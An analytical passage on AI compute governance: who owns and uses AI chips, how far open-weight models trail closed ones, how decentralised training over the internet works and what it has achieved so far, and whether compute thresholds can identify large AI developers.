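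Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta use many of their own chips to choose advertisements and posts, and Google rents others out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers actually used in December 2025, mainly from disclosures about electrical power, company filings and studies of data centres:

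| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold around 20 million by then, but some had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long installation takes, and concludes that the five probably used less than half of the total. OpenAI's share was about 10 to 15 per cent. The compute that the five did not use probably went to smaller developers, to running open-weight models, and to recommendation systems,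 image generators, biology and robotics.

The five leading developers do not control most of the world's AI chips, but very few others have nearly as many. OpenAI had about 160 times as much computing power as Alps, the machine that trained Apertus. Each of Alps's processors is roughly as powerful as an H100.

Computing power is probably becoming more concentrated among the largest users. OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. If the two largest users began with a fifth of the total and kept growing that much faster than the world, they would hold around 80 per cent within five years. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration, since chip production or money could run short first.

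For shared rules, who owns the computers matters as much as who uses them. A handful of American cloud companies supply the computers on which OpenAI and Anthropic train their models, so a government could in principle learn about large training runs from the cloud companies as well as from the developers. One difficulty is that Google both supplies computers to Anthropic and competes with it.

### Derivatives of published models

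Counts of the derivatives made after a model is published are much larger and much less reliable. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 count by Hugging Face in which Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Meta's Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Google's models had 82,506. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed copies of other developers' models and versions ready for fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, DeepSeek's models had only about 6,000 derivatives in mid-2025, although they were among the best open models available.

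Lambert and Brand use a narrower definition. They count a model as a derivative only if its uploader has tagged it with the name of its parent model, the parent is one of the roughly 1,500 models they track, and people have downloaded the derivative more than five times. They exclude copies that were only repackaged to run on a home computer. Even so, spam got through the filter in June 2024, and the count misses derivatives whose uploaders leave out the tag.

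Their monthly series shows that the lead changed quickly. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent. Most new adaptations therefore start from one company's models, even though the people who make them may be scattered around the world.

Qwen's lead comes largely from small models. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which hobbyists and small firms can afford to run and alter. People apparently fine-tune these small models but rent large ones through services such as OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to models running on other companies' machines. The ranking on OpenRouter is different. In January 2026, DeepSeek led the open models there with 31 per cent of the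 tokens, followed by the electronics company Xiaomi with 27 per cent.

Download totals are even harder to interpret. Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, which at a constant rate would be less than a billion in six months. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's open models had passed 3 billion downloads in the previous six months. Real growth, a longer list of models and automated traffic could each explain some of the difference.

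### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Anyone can copy and alter open-weight models, and how much this matters depends on how good the models are. Researchers usually measure how good they are by their lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

Epoch AI has estimated several times how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, and lists the results in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the first public estimate from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The Decoder reports another estimate, from a group called Lyptus Research.

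| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of the hacking tasks that models can finish | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
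| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

For its general estimate, Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

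The words "not significantly better" make this a generous test. Epoch resampled its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model of April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its margin of error ran from 148 to 159, so under the lenient rule it could count as level with models considerably newer than GPT-5.

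AISI compared models more directly by giving them 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall through poor long-term planning even when it has enough hacking knowledge.

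Much of the difference between the four-month and seven-month estimates therefore comes from the tests, but timing adds to it. AISI compared release dates, so it measured the lag at its shortest, when the open model was new. Epoch's general figure is a daily average, so it also includes the weeks when the best open model was getting older and nobody had published a better one.

The best closed models also improve in jumps. In April 2026 two of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would match them, and it had yet to test Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of July. The better evidence on the trend is AISI's comparison with its own internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, which put the lag at 6 to 10 months.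 The difference between AISI's July figure and Epoch's October one does not show that the gap had widened. On hacking, the gap had probably narrowed by mid-2026, while on general ability it had changed little.

All of these estimates understate how far open models are behind the best AI in existence, because they leave out unreleased models. Epoch can only score a model that has enough public test results, and laboratories sometimes hold their strongest models back. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the lag measured from its release leaves out those three months. The company and any government it has told can use that time to prepare, while everyone else can start only when they learn what the model can do.

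There are smaller biases in both directions. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public tests, so public scores overstate their ability. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

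Even allowing generously for all this, the lag is probably well under a year and a half. If AI developers took two years to agree on rules for a new ability, as the biologists did, people could probably download a model with that ability before the rules were ready. Using it would also be inexpensive. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

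### Few sources, many copies

All those derivatives depend on a few companies that choose to publish their models. The open models that came closest to the frontier in the Epoch and AISI comparisons were from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. All three companies are Chinese, and China has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so concentrated chip ownership evidently did not keep them from following a few months behind the frontier.

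A few companies' decisions could slow the supply of strong open base models. Meta, whose Llama models were once the usual starting point for derivatives, offered its April 2026 model Muse Spark only through a service, according to Epoch's data. Alibaba has done the same with some of its larger Qwen models. These choices affect what people will be able to adapt next year. Rules for the companies that publish strong base models would cover perhaps a dozen organisations, while rules for everyone who adapts them would cover hundreds of thousands of uploads.

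### What the counts miss

The largest gap in these counts is private use, which may show up as a single download. People also get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Lambert and Brand find that other available usage data show the same trends as Hugging Face's downloads, so downloads are probably a fair guide to which models are popular. They are less useful for counting the people who matter most for misuse, because someone who fine-tunes a model for a harmful purpose has good reason not to upload the result.

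The other gap is undisclosed training, because Epoch's database includes only models that somebody has made public. Its coverage is also less complete for models further from the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train, of which only 156 met its criteria for a notable model. The largest models usually become known eventually, though often months after their training. A government could train one in secret, and a training run spread over many small sites would be harder to notice than one in a single large building.

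Large data centres are difficult to hide. Epoch finds them with satellite images and building permits, and estimates their power supply and number of chips. As of early 2026, this work covered less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a complete register would require owners to report what they have.

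## Training runs spread over the internet

Satellite images and building permits help to find AI developers only while training a large model requires a large building. Since 2024, a few small companies have been testing a way for people in different countries to lend their computers to a single training run over the ordinary internet. The method works, but its models are far behind the leading ones, and the companies have kept more control than the word "decentralised" suggests.

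### Why training normally needs one site

To train a large model quickly, developers make many copies of it and give each copy different text to learn from. At every step, each copy computes a list of proposed changes to its weights, called the gradient. The copies then swap gradients, average them and all make the same change, so they are identical when the next step begins. In a data centre, a step can take less than a second.

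No copy can move on until the exchange is finished, so the slowest link limits the speed of them all. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues report in *Agora* (2026) that links between chips in one server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, and links between servers carry tens. An internet connection of 200 megabits a second carries 0.025 gigabytes a second. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that distance also adds delay, because light travels through optical fibre at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and data lose a little time at every connection along the way. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years with the ordinary method and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

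Machines also fail. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. A company that owns all its hardware can swap in a spare and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Restarting this way would not work in a network of strangers' computers, where somebody leaves every few minutes.

### Training alone for longer

Most of the internet runs descend from a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

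1. All k participants start with the same weights, θ.
2. Participant i trains alone on its own share of the text for H steps, and ends up with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
3. The participants send each other the differences, θ − θᵢ, and average them:

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

4. Each participant uses Δ to update the shared weights, giving some weight to the direction of earlier rounds, and the next round begins.

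If participants train alone for 500 steps between exchanges (H = 500), they communicate 500 times less often than if they exchanged after every step. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight participants and a model of 150 million weights. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same data and computation. Exchanging every 1,000 steps gave a perplexity only 2.9 per cent worse than exchanging every 50. But the largest model they tested had 400 million weights, which was tiny even then.

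Later results were less favourable. The copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, which makes training less efficient as participants are added. Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the same trend continued to 10,000 participants, they would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equivalent model.

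For a model with 72 billion weights, one full exchange at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight is 144 gigabytes. Sending that at 100 megabits a second takes 11,520 seconds, or 3.2 hours. The table shows the savings by dividing this time by the number of steps between exchanges.

| Method | Data sent per exchange | Time to send at 100 Mbit/s | Sending time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
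| Exchange after 30 steps | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 6.4 minutes |
| Exchange after 500 steps | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 23 seconds |
| Exchange after 30 steps, compressed | 2 GB | 2.6 minutes | 5 seconds |

The last row uses the settings that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues chose for a real model of this size (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change sent took 14 bits, two for its approximate value and 12 for its position. The participant kept a running total of the changes it had left out and added them to the next round's changes, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

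Lidin and colleagues describe this as more than 146-fold compression, but they compare it with a gradient stored at 32 bits per weight. Against the 16 bits in the example, the saving is still a very good 73-fold, which gives the 2 gigabytes. Participants computed for 20 minutes between exchanges, or 40 seconds per step, so an extra five seconds would be tolerable.

The reported timings are harder to accept. The paper gives an average pause of 70 seconds per round, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second and downloads to 500. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes takes about 143 seconds, and fetching the files of 19 other participants takes another ten minutes. Either the connections were faster than stated or the files were smaller. The run evidently succeeded, but someone with a modest connection might not have been able to keep up.

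### The runs so far

The first large demonstration was INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights organised by the start-up Prime Intellect. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, trained it on a trillion tokens and published the result. Thirty companies and individuals supplied machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, though never more than 14 machines at once. The machines worked alone for about 38 minutes, then spent between one and seven minutes exchanging changes. With machines on three continents, the chips were busy 83 per cent of the time. (The 400-fold saving in communication that the report announces again assumes a 32-bit baseline, and would be 200-fold against 16 bits.)

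INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. When Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent, it got 32.7 per cent. Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that Meta had trained in a data centre on twice as much text, got 41.7 per cent. INTELLECT-1 was probably weak mostly because it was trained with little compute, since Epoch AI rates it about level with a conventionally trained Qwen model that used a similar amount.

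Nous Research, another start-up, then began training Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, with participants it had approved. The model is unfinished, although the run often appears in lists of successes. Lidin and colleagues still called the run ongoing in 2026. The version they tested, from the first run, had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing.

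Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026, is the largest completed run with published weights and test results. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could take part without permission, and participants earned cryptocurrency for useful work through a network called Bittensor. To keep out cheats, a program called a validator checked whether a participant's changes improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether the changes helped more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, a test that someone who copied another participant's work would fail. On average, 24 participants submitted changes in each round, and about 17 of the submissions counted. At least 70 participants contributed at some point.

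Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On several other tests, Covenant-72B trailed Llama 2 70B by a few points. These results are a real achievement for a training run spread over the internet, but Llama 2 came out in 2023. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

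The rule of thumb for training compute gives 6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹², or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is about 4.8% of 10²⁵ FLOP and less than 0.5% of 10²⁶. The Swiss institutes used about 14 times as much for Apertus.

About a week after the announcement, 0G Labs (2026) claimed in a press release that it had trained a larger decentralised model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025. The number of weights is not enough to tell which run used more compute, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. 0G Labs said it had begun to retrain the model in public and would release the weights when it finished. Until then, the claim is best left out of the record.

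The latest run, by contrast, used smaller machines. Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, with 8.6 billion weights, between 14 May and 23 June 2026. It cut the model into seven stages, which text passes through in order. Each machine holds one stage rather than a full copy of the model, so a single graphics card is enough. But the machines must constantly pass intermediate results to one another, so Pluralis restricted those results to a form that takes up a hundredth of the space.

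Avraham and colleagues report that 330 machines from outside contributors took part, with no more than about 60 at a time. Owners joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of chip capacity as a cluster of H100s. More than half of the machines had a gaming card, but the median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so many were probably rented servers rather than typical consumer computers.

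The Pluralis-8B run is better evidence about how the network performed than about how good the model is. Training error stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre, but both models used the same compressed design, so the comparison cannot show how much worse the compression made the model. The run also ended 60,000 steps into a 154,900-step schedule, so it never reached the final stage, when such schedules shrink the adjustments to the model so that it can settle.

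| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who could join | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved sponsors | Completed, 2024 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion when tested | 2.9 × 10²³ when tested | Approved participants | Unfinished when tested |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 chips | Completed, 2026 |
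| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable graphics card, subject to checks | Ended 39 per cent of the way through its schedule |

Other designs are at an earlier stage. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that gives each block of a model its own learning target, so that a machine can train one block without waiting for the others. In small tests its results came close to those of ordinary training, but in simulations of a slow network they got much worse once fewer than about 60 per cent of updates arrived on time. Toth and Oprisa have not yet trained a large model this way.

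### Whether the gap could close

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years, around the end of 2030. Epoch's own estimate is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold.

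Epoch does not expect this to happen, and later runs support its doubts. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute of the largest completed run grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the later Pluralis-8B used only a fifteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B. Much of the earlier growth was possible because runs started very small, so adding a few dozen good chips could multiply the total.

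Bandwidth probably won't stop these networks. Epoch thinks developers could combine several known ways of saving it, and bigger models have an advantage in designs like Pluralis's, because the computation in each stage grows faster than the data passing between stages. Finding enough computers is harder. Epoch looked at two precedents for assembling them. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, was once faster than the world's 500 top supercomputers combined. At its peak speed, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, enough to train a leading model of a few years ago. Bitcoin's network contains some $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

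Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is a very good precedent for decentralised training. Folding@home's volunteers were donating to medical research, while Bitcoin miners earn money. Folding@home's work also divides into separate pieces far more easily than training does. Someone with a machine that can train a large model can usually rent it out, so a decentralised network has to pay a competitive price or find people who care about the cause. Pluralis turned away most of those who tried to join, but the 3.3 million requests came from only 612 internet addresses, so the number of requests overstates demand.

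Large companies have little reason to train over the public internet, since they can build data centres that do the job more efficiently. They can also adopt any improvement that the small networks publish. Equal compute alone would not let the small networks match the companies' models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used at most about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and much of the difference in ability comes from better methods and data.

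The Decentralization Research Center is sympathetic to decentralisation, but its *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026) accepts that frontier-scale training remains concentrated. It adds that alternatives can be worthwhile without matching the frontier.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Large companies already spread training over several sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. People often call this decentralised too, which confuses the discussion of oversight. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose calling training distributed when one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and decentralised when a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them.

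Distributed training does not hide a developer very well. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres capable of frontier training, even when the training is split across multiple sites. Authorities could track these companies' chip purchases, and laying fibre-optic cables between sites requires conspicuous construction work.

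Decentralised training could further reduce visibility. If nobody runs the network, regulators have no one to question or to order to switch it off. Kryś and colleagues also warn that training methods that need little communication between computers could make it easier to avoid rules based on training compute.

By their strict definition, however, fully decentralised training did not yet exist in 2025, and it is doubtful whether the 2026 runs qualify. Prime Intellect and Nous chose their participants. Pluralis used a central program, the Authorizer, to check every machine and give it a temporary pass, so the company could remove a participant by not renewing the pass. Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last stages, which accounted for 30 per cent of the network's computing capacity. Covenant-72B came closest to open participation, but Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. According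 to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling it alone and of cutting off Covenant's payments. Steeves did not address the accusations directly. Dare was a party to the dispute, but it would probably not have arisen if nobody had been in charge.

These projects have also been very public, with live dashboards and appeals for participants. A group that wants hundreds of strangers to lend it computers has to advertise, which makes secrecy difficult. For now, regulators with questions about one of these runs would know which group to contact.

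The danger of decentralised training also depends on which models are already available. Chinese companies publish models far more capable than Covenant-72B, so someone looking for a dangerous capability would have no reason to train a model with strangers. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more if those companies stop publishing. They suggest judging it by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models already available, which is very small today.

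Decentralised reinforcement learning may become important sooner than decentralised initial training. In this later stage, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score best. Most of the work is generating attempts, which separate computers can do with little communication. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to further train an existing model with 32 billion weights, producing INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they are unsure whether decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained the next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. But a network that starts from a strong published model needs far less compute than one that starts from nothing, so the thousandfold gap in initial training is only partly reassuring.

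But decentralised training could also improve privacy and spread power more widely. If training took place on their own computers, hospitals or carmakers, for example, might let a model learn from records they would never hand over. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training may have a real advantage here. None of the completed runs tested this, because they used public web text.

The argument that decentralised training could spread power is stronger. Clark, in *Import AI 439*, calls decentralised training a "political technology" because it could let universities, governments and independent groups pool their computers, at a time when about five companies set the frontier. But in the INTELLECT-1, Covenant and Pluralis runs, the organisers chose the design, the data and the schedule, and contributors decided only whether to take part.

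Pluralis's approach suggests how a group might share a model without giving everyone a copy. Each contributor holds only one stage, so none of them can take the whole model, and the company is working on ways to make the weights impossible to extract. In principle, many people could then own a model jointly without its abilities spreading to anyone who wanted to download it. Pluralis-8B did not test this. The company ran machines in every stage and regularly saved copies of the weights, so it could presumably have assembled the complete model at any time.

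## How to tell a large developer from a small one

Regulators need a formula to identify large AI developers beyond obvious ones such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and companies need one to know in advance which rules apply to them. Networks of strangers' computers are still far too small to train a leading model, so the obvious thing to look for is an organisation with a great deal of computing power, which is where most proposals have started.

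### Why compute came first

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governing AI through compute. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and electricity. Compute is excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell someone chips, whereas a published method is hard to withhold. It is quantifiable because chips and operations can be counted. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the only machines that can print their finest patterns.

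*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, adds that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, from the size of the model and the amount of training text. A rule can therefore take effect before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The expense of a large run also keeps universities and small companies out of the rule's scope without a special exemption.

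However, compute predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, better than it predicts the model's abilities. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, but a particular ability can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, for example, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A compute threshold therefore cannot show which models are dangerous, and the article recommends using it only as a filter to select models for further scrutiny.

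### Who would have the records

Under a compute threshold, the developer counts its own computing operations and reports the total. There is no agreed standard for which operations to count. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so two companies could report different figures for the same work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that no government had set up an independent technical way to check these reports.

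A register of large computer clusters could help a government tell large developers from small ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold for companies that rent out computers. It required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with links between machines faster than 100 gigabits a second. That is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A register with that cut-off would miss computers that can train quite large models. Alps, a Swiss machine with 10,752 processors, falls well below it. But at the speed its processors reached on Apertus, about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second each, the whole machine could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about five weeks.

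Customer checks would require cloud companies, like banks, to know who their clients are. A provider would record who owns the customer, who runs it and what the computing is for. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches the regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers already keep most of the records needed for this because they use them for billing. They can also tell training from other work fairly well. Classifiers using measurements such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, though researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

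These checks would reveal OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, but not a company that trains on chips it owns. They are also out of favour with American legislators. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on cloud companies, but the frontier AI laws that California and New York later passed bind only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

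Chip records would help identify large developers that own their hardware. A register could follow each advanced chip from the factory through every sale, starting from what the makers already know about their first buyers. It would lose track of smuggled chips and would not show who was renting the legal ones. Current export controls have the same weakness. They depend on somebody being able to verify where a chip is and who is using it after the sale, and Ansari points out that they provide no way to do so.

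In principle, the chips could do the counting. An H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

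Electricity meters are a cruder tool, but they already exist. BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average during training. A large data centre uses far more, but its meter readings cannot show whether it is training a model or running a climate simulation. No published study gives a rate of false alarms.

The information is spread across developers, companies that rent out computing power, chip sellers and electricity companies. For a complete picture, a regulator would have to combine their records, including those from other countries.

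### What efficiency does to a fixed threshold

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a result that now takes C₀ operations will take, after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated g at about six. Older research cited in the law-journal article found that efficiency doubled every nine months, which makes g about 2.5. The table starts with a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

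| Years from now | Sixfold a year | Doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

At the faster rate, the requirement falls below 10²⁵ after 15 months. After three years it falls to about what Covenant-72B used, so a network of strangers could achieve the same result.

That last step is probably too quick, because many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains this with an invented example in which a new design saves about 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run at 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A rate measured on the largest models is therefore a poor guide to what a small group can do with a small budget. Even so, with either rate in the table, a threshold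 of 10²⁶ FLOP loses most of its meaning within about two years.

Anthropic says most of its Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a rule that applies to individual models above that level would miss some of the best models in the world.

When Anthropic supported California's law, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The company expects the change to cover more of its own models than of most competitors' models, because it thinks it trains more efficiently. The recommendation is more credible because companies rarely ask for rules that would burden them more than their rivals.

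But a threshold of 10²⁵ leaves out the leading Chinese open-weight models of last winter, and any threshold low enough to include them would also include Apertus, which is much weaker.

Training compute also leaves out the compute used when people run a model. A developer can get better answers from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods, though the figures are illustrative. The thresholds the paper surveys in European, American and British policy all ignore compute at the time of use.

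### Whether anyone can govern general computing

The policy analyst Dean Ball saw much of this coming in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. As computing gets cheaper, more and more small companies cross a fixed threshold, so a regulator has to raise it. As training gets more efficient, small models gain the abilities that large ones had, so the same regulator has to lower it. (Ball joined OpenAI in June 2026, according to Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, but wrote the essay well before that.)

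Raising and lowering a threshold serve different aims, and Ball's dilemma arises only for someone who tries to do both with one number. A regulator that wants to identify the leading companies can use a moving threshold, such as the one Kumar and Manning considered, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest. But that threshold stops covering models with last year's abilities once the leaders build much larger ones. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability needs a threshold that falls each year until it covers university laboratories.

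Ball objects more broadly that governments do not control computing in general and should stop assuming they do. AI chips have other legitimate uses, data centres are everywhere, and anyone who knows the published threshold can evade it by splitting a training run among three or four providers and staying below the limit at each one. Ball expects attempts at control to push AI development out of sight, as prohibition did with drugs.

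The usual reply is that finding a few very large users doesn't require governing all computers. The number of chips needed for a run is the total compute divided by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. At Apertus's speed per chip, 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 37,000 chips. If the run were split evenly across four cloud companies, each would still supply more than 9,000 chips, an order large enough for a salesperson to remember. Splitting a run across companies is also difficult to engineer, and Ball was unsure that it would ever work.

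The reply gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. After two years at the sixfold rate, the same result takes 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1,000 chips for 100 days. Split among four providers, that is about 260 chips each, and a busy cloud company has many customers of that size. So the sceptics are mostly wrong about this year's frontier, but increasingly right about abilities that were at the frontier two or three years ago. They are already right about fine-tuning and running a published model, which take too little computing to show up in any plausible system of records.

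Records still have value even if some people evade them. Ansari argues that equipment should have to show signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras do, rather than be impossible to tamper with. Ball conceded that compute thresholds were a reasonable way to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to discuss their plans with the government. That aim is modest, but it is most of what a method for identifying large developers has to achieve.

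### Counting money instead

Dean Ball later proposed an alternative with Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They suggested regulating the company rather than the model, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. They argued mainly that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its weights, what it does with models it has not released, and whether its staff can raise concerns. A rule that applies to a single finished model will address most of this behaviour late or not at all.

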